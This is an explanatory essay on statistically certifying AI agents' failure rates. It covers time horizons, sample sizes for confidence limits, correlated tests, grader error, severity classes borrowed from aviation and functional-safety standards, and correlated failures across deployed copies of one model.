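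AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A buyer who needs only a 50% success rate would conclude that Opus 4.5 can handle tasks about twice as long as GPT-5 can. A buyer who needs 80% would see almost no difference between the two models, and would reject both for a job that takes a person an hour.

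Newer models have much longer horizons, but only for METR's kind of task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's tasks. From company data on real research work, he estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Some of the difference comes from how people time the work, since a specialist may need only a tenth of the time that METR's generally skilled workers take.

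### From 80% to 99%

Much useful work requires better than 80%, so it would be convenient to calculate the 99% horizon from the ones METR reports. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do so. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed so far. If this rate is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance, halving with every additional 50% horizon, T₅₀:

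chance of success on a task of length t = (½)^(t / T₅₀)

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps and that failing any one of them ruins the whole. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This makes the 80% horizon 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

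| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord used, but more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. Individual estimates are noisy, but all four models fall short of the prediction.

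Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, κ, that describes how the hazard changes during a task. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower κ means the hazard falls as the task goes on. He found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and a κ of 0.37 for humans. This convinced Ord, who gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was still puzzled by the wide gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons. An unusually low κ would explain the gap, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models.

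In OpenAI's figures for real research tasks, success also falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. With a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would fall to about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI estimates 35%.

A falling hazard may mean that agents recover from some of their mistakes. It may also come from averaging over easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025, because the average hazard can fall even when the hazard within each task is constant. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5 always solves some tasks and always fails others.

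A falling hazard, whatever its cause, is a problem for anyone who needs 99% reliability. A system with a falling hazard succeeds more often on long tasks and fails more often on short ones than a system with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. A Weibull curve drawn through both of its horizons gives between two and three seconds, and a curve of the type METR uses gives about seven seconds. Nobody can test programming work that takes only seconds, so these figures mainly show how poorly two points determine the far end of a curve.

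Hamilton used all the data to compare the Weibull curve with METR's for 14 models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them. But Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. According to Hamilton, distinguishing the curves could take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If 2% of the short tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. Analysis choices already affect the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered it by up to 20% for recent models.

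METR expects time horizons at higher success levels to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones. Even if that is right, a buyer can't use the growth rate without knowing the current horizon at the success level they need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks don't provide that missing figure, however. A shop that needs 99% success on requests that take a clerk five minutes has to run the agent on many of those requests and count the failures.

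## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

A shop can test an agent by drawing requests at random, running the agent once on each and counting the failures. It can calculate beforehand how many requests it needs to support a claimed failure rate, and that number rises steeply as the claimed rate falls. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that the grader detects failures and that nobody reruns a failed test without reporting it.

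### When no test fails

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of all requests. It gets one randomly drawn request right with probability 1 − p and two in a row with probability (1 − p)², so its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 requests without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 299.

The zero-failure rule uses this in reverse. The tester chooses a limit p and a small probability α, usually 5%, and runs enough tests that

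(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

If none of them fails, the tester can say with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p. An agent with a failure rate of p or higher could also get through the whole set without failing, but it would do so at most 5% of the time.

| Claimed limit | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
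| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the values in the 95% column are close to 3/p. Equivalently, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulatory guidance on drug safety also uses 3/n, with n as the number of trial patients, to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale.

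In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to eight public test suites, most of which check whether a model gives harmful answers. Seven are large enough to support a 1% limit on the failure rate, but none can support 0.1%, because the largest has only 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used suite, 59% of the time.

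The shop receives 2,995 requests in a few hours, so grading them takes most of the time. At five minutes per request, the grading needed to support a limit of 0.1% takes a clerk about 250 hours, and a limit of 0.01% takes about 2,500. Supporting the shop's limit for serious failures, one in 100,000, would take nearly 300,000 clean tests.

### When some tests fail

An agent with a pass mark of 2% will usually make a few mistakes in testing, and the tester then needs a rule that allows for them. The standard one is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If x of n tests fail, its upper limit p̄ is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly α:

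Σ C(n, k) p̄ᵏ (1 − p̄)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summing over k from 0 to x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. With x = 0, only one term is left, and the equation becomes the zero-failure rule. With 12 failures in 1,000 tests, the equation gives the 1.9% upper limit on the shop's rate of wrong refunds. To prove a limit of 1% with one failure allowed, the tester needs 473 tests, compared with 299 when no failures are allowed.

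A certificate should also state whether its 95% confidence level is one-sided, because two certifiers who both write "95%" may mean different things. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval to bound how often a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt, splitting α between an upper and a lower limit. At 95% confidence, that convention requires 368 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A pass mark concerns only the upper limit, so 299 tests without a failure are enough.

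Many evaluators use a simpler formula, which treats the observed rate p̂ as normally distributed:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

If the agent passes every test, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, so by this formula three successful tests would prove that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the formula is unreliable well beyond this extreme case. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The formula's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

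They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, a much better approximation, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. This is good advice for comparing models but less good for setting a pass mark. Wilson's one-sided 95% upper limit falls to 1% after 268 tests without a failure, but an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of passing that many in a row. Clopper–Pearson keeps that chance at or below 5% for every failure rate, which a certificate promising 95% confidence needs.

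### False passes and false refusals

The confidence level caps the chance of a false pass, in which an agent with a failure rate at or above the limit gets a certificate, but not the chance of a false refusal, in which an agent well below the limit is denied one. An agent exactly at the 1% limit passes the 299-test rule 5% of the time, as intended. But an agent that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests and being refused.

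Allowing more failures in a longer test reduces this risk. Every row below proves a limit of 1% at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests | Refusals if the true rate is 0.5% | Refusals if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 68% | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 61% | 3% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 43% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 23% | under 0.1% |

The zero-failure rule is therefore cheap only for developers whose agents are far better than the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a formula for planning a test that limits both errors. If Wiesbrock's p₀ is the limit and p the rate the developer expects, then

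n ≥ (z_r √(p(1 − p)) + z_f √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where z_r and z_f depend on the permitted chances of a false refusal and a false pass, and equal 1.645 for 5%. If the refund agent really fails on 1.2% of requests and the limit is 2%, holding both errors to 5% takes about 2,620 tests. The formula uses a normal approximation, so the tester should check the final plan with the exact equation.

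False refusals also become more common when a certificate sets a separate limit for each group of customers. If the shop required 299 tests without a failure in each of ten groups, an agent that failed 0.1% of the time in every group would pass all ten only 5% of the time.

Refusing to certify an agent doesn't show that its failure rate exceeds the limit. One failure in 299 tests is an observed rate of 0.33% with an upper confidence bound of 1.6%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, therefore allows a third verdict. The result is a pass if the whole confidence interval for the agent's success rate is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. In its example, an agent that needs 85% success has an interval starting at 78.9% after 50 trials, so the tester can't yet certify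 it.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

The zero-failure rule multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Running the same request several times breaks this assumption. If an agent always gives the same answer to the same request, ten runs provide no more information than one.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If a tester runs each task m times and the results within a task have correlation ρ, then

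effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a tester runs 300 tasks ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent tests. Ten more runs of each task would raise this only to 571, and further repeats could never raise it above 600. Running 3,000 separate tasks once each would give 3,000 independent tests.

If all 3,000 runs succeed, Kaur warns against putting 545 into the zero-failure rule, which would give a limit of 0.55%. The design effect describes how much an average varies, not how likely it is that every run succeeds. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own failure probability. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of 0.34%. Results with no failures contain no evidence about the correlation, so the tester has to get it from another source. Without a reliable estimate, the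 tester can safely count only 300 tests, one per task, and claim a limit of 1%.

The unit of counting can be unclear even in published results. Kaur describes a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which the model gave a worse answer than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The count supports a failure rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

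Different tasks can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. The usual 95% intervals were almost equally wide in both cases, but in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

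The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the correlation between tasks from the same software project was about 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from all twelve projects. The refund agent's tests could be correlated in the same way if many of the sampled requests concerned one recalled product. The shop can reduce this correlation by drawing requests from several months.

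Qiu's correction estimates the correlation from other results and multiplies the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the GSM-Symbolic draws that used fewer templates. Resampling whole templates from the test itself gave only 85% coverage with ten templates, because so few templates give little information about how much templates differ. The correlation also depends on the model, so an estimate from one agent may not apply to another.

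### Models that separate tasks from runs

Hierarchical models handle the problem more fully by estimating both how much tasks differ and how much runs of the same task differ. NIST's main publication on the subject, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" on all questions like those in the benchmark, which is the kind a certificate needs.

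They use generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version,

ln(s / (1 − s)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where s is the chance of a correct answer. The difficulties are random draws from a common distribution, so the fitted model also describes questions that nobody has asked yet. They tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages give, with similar estimates.

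An example in the summary shows why the split matters. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one on reading tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. Adding questions would therefore improve the estimate for tables, while repeating questions would help more for logic than for tables.

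Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried, only a hierarchical Bayesian model reached its stated coverage on grouped questions at every sample size. Their test favoured it somewhat, because they generated the data from the model they then fitted.

These methods are most useful when there are enough failures to learn from. With few or no failures, the result depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The three limits above (0.34%, 0.55% and 1%) all come from the same 3,000 successful runs.

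### Trying again after a refusal

A developer whose agent fails can repair it and test it again, but even with a fresh sample, each attempt gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. If the agent's failure rate stays exactly at the limit and it has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The certifier can allow for five attempts by testing each at 99% confidence, which takes 459 clean tests instead of 299 for a 1% limit. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the certifier can halve the permitted chance of a false pass each time, starting with 2.5% for the first attempt and 1.25% for the second. The total chance of a false pass then stays below 5% however often the developer returns. The first three attempts would need 368, 437 and 505 clean tests.

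This works only if the certifier knows about every attempt. A developer could hire five certifiers and publish only the favourable report, so the certificate should list earlier attempts and certifiers should share a register of them. Private tests on the developer's own samples do no harm, because passing them doesn't earn a certificate.

### Stopping rules

The same thing can happen within a single test. A tester who sees one failure in 299 may continue to 473, then to 628 after a second failure, applying the usual limit each time. For an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time, the chance of passing at one of these points rises from 5% to 7.6% with the first extension and to 9.3% with the second.

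A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping points and the pass rule in advance. For example, the tester could pass an agent after 350 clean tests, continue to 514 if there has been exactly one failure, and reject it at the second failure. An agent at the 1% limit would still pass no more than 5% of the time. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would be wrongly rejected about as often as in the fixed 473-test plan, but would take about 380 tests on average.

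The tester can even check for a pass after every result. In a simple version of the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a score that starts at 1. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, each success multiplies the score by 0.999 / 0.99 and each failure multiplies it by 0.001 / 0.01, or one tenth. The agent passes if the score reaches 20. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the test lasts. An agent that never fails needs 332 tests to pass instead of 299, and each failure adds about 254 to the number of successes needed.

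### Graders who miss failures

A count of zero failures may also mean that nobody looked carefully for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

If a grader catches 80% of failures, the recorded failure rate is 0.8 times the true one. If 2,995 tests produce no recorded failures, the recorded rate is below 0.1%, but the true rate may be as high as 0.125% (0.1% / 0.8). Proving that the true rate is below 0.1% with this grader takes 3,744 tests with no recorded failures.

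The 80% is itself an estimate. If the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, the true share it catches could be as low as 68%, which raises the limit to about 0.15%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%. The known failures must also resemble the ones this agent makes, since a grader can become too lenient with newer models, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge did.

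False alarms cause the opposite error, in which a reliable agent fails certification. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of correct refunds as failures, a perfect agent would fail under the 299-test rule 78% of the time.

A certifier can correct for both by having people grade a random sample that the program has also graded:

failure rate ≈ program's rate on many cases + average of (human grade − program's grade) on the shared sample

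Each grade is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose the program marks 1.2% of 20,000 requests as failures. On another 2,000, clerks find 30 failures and the program marks 24, missing eight real failures and adding two false alarms. The correction is 6 / 2,000, or 0.3 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 1.5%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 4,800 human grades. The clerks' grades alone give an upper limit of 2.03%, just over the shop's pass mark, while combining them with the program's grades gives about 1.8%. The 1.8% limit relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with only ten disagreements.

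The method saves much less work when the limit is very low. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the requests the program approved were really failures, people would have to check 2,995 of them and find no failures.

### What 95% confidence does not mean

The 95% confidence from a clean run of 299 tests describes the testing method. It is not the probability that this particular agent is under the 1% limit, or the share of certified agents that are, because the share of bad agents among those that pass also depends on which agents are submitted for testing.

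Suppose 1,000 agents take the 299-test exam. If 900 of them fail just over 1% of the time, about 45 will pass by luck. If the other 100 fail 0.1% of the time, about 74 will pass. So 45 of the 119 certified agents, or 38%, exceed the 1% limit, even though the certifier made no mistakes and used 95% confidence throughout. With 900 good agents and 100 bad ones, fewer than 1% of the certificates would be wrong.

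A Bayesian statement does give a probability that this agent meets the limit, but it needs a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. Then

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the result if the agent is bad / chance if it is good)

In the example, the odds that an agent is bad start at 9 to 1. A bad agent has a 5% chance of a clean run and a good one has a 74% chance, so a clean run lowers the odds to about 0.6 to 1, which is the same 38% probability.

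Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 299 tests without a failure, this prior gives a 95.1% probability that the rate is below 1%, almost the same as the confidence level. But before any testing, it gives the agent only a 1% chance of meeting the limit, which may be too harsh for a mature product. A developer could choose a more generous prior and need fewer tests, so a certifier who makes Bayesian statements should fix the prior in advance and publish it.

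The Bayesian approach can also help decide how much evidence to demand. Kaur sets the threshold from the odds before the test that the system is bad, and from how much worse it is to approve a bad system than to delay a good one. If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong delay and the odds start even, the test has to reduce the odds of a bad system by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% to that standard takes 915 tests with no failures.

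## Weighing failures by how serious they are

A test that only counts failures gives a €10 overpayment the same weight as €5,000 sent to a stranger. Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents for its 10,000 requests a day. The first overpays by €10 on 1% of requests. The second sends €5,000 to a stranger on one request in 50,000. Neither makes any other mistakes. Each agent costs the shop an average of €1,000 a day, but the second agent's failure rate is 500 times lower, and it has a 99% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure.

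### Three ways to count harm

One remedy is to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and add up the results:

expected loss = Σ (probability of a kind of failure × loss from it)

Both agents have an expected loss of €0.10 per request, so a certifier using only expected loss would treat them as equal. That is reasonable for a business that can absorb any single loss, because the risky agent would make about 73 wrong payments a year and its yearly cost would usually be within 25% of the careless agent's €365,000. Treating them as equal is less reasonable for a shop that one bad week could close. Calculating expected loss also requires putting a price on every harm, including a leaked home address. Rabanser and colleagues use severity weights instead of prices, but their weights count one serious violation as equal to four minor ones.

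A certificate can instead set a separate limit for each severity class. The refund certificate allows 2% wrong amounts and one serious failure in 100,000 requests. The careless agent meets both limits, while the risky agent has twice the permitted rate of serious failures. Nobody has to put a price on each kind of failure, and a developer can't make up for payments to strangers by getting more of the small amounts right. However, all failures within a class count equally, so an agent that sent €50,000 to a stranger once in 200,000 requests would pass, although it would cost €2,500 a day on average.

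The third approach, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the loss over only the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5% of days. The careless agent makes about 100 mistakes every day, so its bad days are much like its good ones. The risky agent makes no mistakes on 82% of days, one on 16% and two or more on nearly 2%.

| | Careless agent | Risky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.002% |
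| Expected loss per day | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| At most 2% wrong amounts | Pass | Pass |
| At most one serious failure in 100,000 | Pass | Fail |
| Average loss on the worst 5% of days | about €1,200 | about €6,900 |

A shop that could afford an average loss of €5,000 on its worst days would accept the careless agent and reject the risky one. But the result depends on whether the certifier ranks days or single requests, and on what share of them it averages. For the worst 1% of single requests, both agents score €10, because every failure of either agent falls within that 1% and the measure is therefore the expected loss divided by 0.01. For the worst 0.01%, the careless agent still scores €10, but the risky one scores €1,000. The certifier therefore has to fix both choices in advance.

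CVaR also requires good information about the largest losses, but a test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of including none of the risky agent's largest losses. Class limits are a better basis for a certificate because a tester only has to sort failures into classes and count them. CVaR is more useful to an owner or insurer who has to keep enough money in reserve to cover a bad day's losses.

### Severity classes in aviation

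Aviation has used class limits since the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or people and is caused by one or more failures or errors.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
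| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

These are orders of magnitude, and for the last two classes the FAA may accept a result up to three times the figure.

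Rabanser and colleagues describe the last figure as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. However, the limit in the guidance applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

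A certifier who applied the limit to each kind of failure, without first dividing it among them, would allow far more harm than intended. If the refund agent has ten kinds of serious failure and the certificate allows each of them once in 100,000 requests, the total could reach one in 10,000, or one a day at 10,000 requests a day.

Aviation certification also requires more than a low failure rate. Apart from narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

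### Target rates for safeguards

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades the safeguard rather than the failure. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. A risk analysis determines how much protection the vessel needs, and therefore which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) applies to the safeguard. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by the 61508 Association, an industry group, lists the targets for each level for safeguards that act rarely. Intertek (2026), a testing company, also gives the targets for safeguards in frequent or constant use.

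| Level | Probability of failure each time the safeguard has to act | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as below 10⁻⁵, a limit ten times too strict for the first column and far too lenient for the second.

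The two columns show why a limit needs a unit. One serious failure in 100,000 requests would be in the SIL 4 range if counted per request. At the shop's 10,000 requests a day, the same rate means one serious failure every 240 hours, or about 4 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, sets its levels by severity, probability of exposure and controllability, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Controllability, which is roughly how easily someone can still prevent the harm, is also useful for classifying the refund agent's failures. A payment that the shop can recall within an hour could belong to a lower class than an irreversible payment of the same amount.

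Certifiers can borrow these classes more easily than the methods used to calculate the rates. Engineers calculate a valve's failure probability from records of how often such valves break, but many failures come from design mistakes. IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases, and more than 60% of the failures were built in before the systems entered service. An agent that misreads the refund policy has this kind of fault. Lundteigen (2026) notes in the university text *Functional Safety* that reliability calculations can't always include such faults. An agent's failure rate therefore has to come from running it on real requests, and whether anyone can test for rates as low as aviation's is a separate question.

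### Where the pass mark comes from

Nessler and colleagues want risk analysis to supply the pass mark. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a manufacturer's help page, gives the calculation for a safeguard that acts rarely:

highest acceptable probability of failure = tolerable rate of harm / rate at which the safeguard has to act

If thieves try to redirect refunds 1,000 times a year and the shop will tolerate one success a year, the agent may fall for at most one attempt in 1,000.

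Weighing failures by how serious they are still requires somebody to choose the tolerable rate. The IEC defines tolerable risk by society's current values, and Lundteigen notes that authorities, companies or society set the criteria, depending on the sector. For AI, Levy and Perl find no figure in the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework or the Council of Europe's convention. Until an authority supplies one, the developer or the buyer will choose it, and the developer has an interest in setting it high. Harms that nobody thought of during the risk analysis will also have no limit.

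Comparing the system with human performance gives a number without requiring that choice. The Concorde regulators did something similar when they started from the accident rate of their day. But an agent can match the clerks' overall failure rate while making mistakes that no clerk would make, such as paying the same refund 40 times. Evaluators therefore have to compare rates separately for each class of failure, and human rates can be hard to obtain, especially for rare and serious errors. The FAA, for example, doesn't consider it feasible to put probabilities on flight crews' errors.

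British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, an operator must keep adding protection until the next step would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. For example, the operator must add a check that costs €50 a day and prevents €1,000 in losses, but not if the check costs €50,000. This pushes developers to do better than a fixed limit. But it doesn't give the tester a number to test against, and the developer usually knows most about what each protection would cost.

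The FAA combines such a duty with a numerical limit for hidden faults that could contribute to a disaster. Manufacturers must eliminate these faults as far as practical. For those that remain, one acceptable method is to multiply the failure rate by the time the fault can stay hidden and keep the result below one in 1,000. A certifier of agents could likewise publish a ceiling based on risk analysis and require developers to add any inexpensive protection they have left out. The certifier would then use human performance to check that the ceiling isn't too generous.

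### Payment caps and human review

The certificate covers the whole system, so the measured failure rate should include the effect of its safeguards. A cap of €500 per payment would reduce the risky agent's loss per failure from €5,000 to €500, and its average cost from €1,000 to €100 a day. The cap is ordinary software outside the model, so a certifier can inspect it directly.

The certificate has to describe the cap exactly. An agent that can send ten payments of €500 can still lose €5,000, so the cap also needs a limit per customer and per day. Refunds above the cap go to a clerk and count as deferrals. The cap does not prevent leaked addresses, so that failure keeps its own limit.

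Human review is harder to count as a safeguard. The FAA lets manufacturers rely on pilots to correct a failure without assigning a probability to pilot error. The manufacturer has to verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may then assume in its analysis that the crew will act correctly.

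That assumption would be too generous for a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds an hour, nearly all of them correct. Refunds are common enough that the shop can measure the clerk's performance by slipping known wrong refunds into the queue and counting how many the clerk approves. The result holds only for a similar workload, so the certificate should state how many approvals each clerk handles per hour.

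### When two safeguards miss the same cases

Suppose the shop uses both an automated checker and a clerk, and each misses 10% of the agent's wrong payments. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term equals 10% only if the cases the checker gets wrong are no harder than average for the clerk. In practice, a convincing forgery is likely to fool both.

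| Wrong payments | Share | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Based on a convincing forgery | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

The two safeguards fail independently within each row, but together they miss nearly seven times as many payments as you would expect from multiplying their overall miss rates. The certifier can avoid this mistake by testing the second safeguard on the cases the first one missed, or by counting only the failures that get past both.

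Engineers call shared failures common-cause failures. The 61508 Association gives an example with two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. By its formulas, one valve alone would fail about once in 105 demands, and two fully independent valves about once in 8,200. If 10% of failures affect both valves at once, the pair fails about once in 950. The second valve reduces the risk ninefold instead of 78-fold, and the pair falls from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range. Shared failures account for about 90% of the remaining risk, so reducing the valves' independent failures would barely help.

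The 10% is an assumption about valves and shouldn't be applied to language models. If the refund agent and its checker use the same model, they may misread the same sentence in the policy. Even with different models, both will be wrong if the order database gives them the wrong customer. The FAA warns about the same problem when one faulty sensor feeds several systems or one event disables both a system and its safeguard.

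Its rule counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If the same rule were applied to AI, a checker built on the agent's own model would get no credit until tests showed which of the agent's errors it catches. This is strict, since even an imperfect checker catches some errors, but the developer can earn the credit by running those tests.

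### Many copies of one model

Failures can also be shared between customers. Suppose a vendor supplies one refund agent to 500 shops. Each day, each shop has a one in 1,000 chance that its agent will start approving false claims, which would cost the shop €10,000. The expected loss across all shops is €5,000 a day.

If the shops fail independently, more than five will fail on the same day only about once in 200 years. If they all fail together because the same model update reaches every shop at once, all 500 will fail on the same day about every three years, with losses of €5 million each time. Each shop's failure rate and expected loss are the same in both cases, so a certificate based on one shop's rate would be the same.

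Real agents will fall between these extremes, but even a small correlation matters. The design effect applies to shops that share a model just as it does to repeated runs of one task. With 500 shops and a correlation of only 0.01 between any two, the variance of the number of failing shops is six times as large as it would be if the shops failed independently. This is another reason to be cautious about comparisons with humans, because clerks at 500 shops might make as many mistakes as the agent but are unlikely to all start making the same one at the same time.

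A single shop may have little reason to care, since its own chance of failure doesn't change, but the vendor, its insurer and the payment system have to deal with all the failures at once. At 10,000 requests per shop, the 500 copies handle 5 million requests a day, so a limit of one serious failure in 100,000 requests permits 50 a day in total. The FAA considers the whole fleet when it defines its strictest class in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type.

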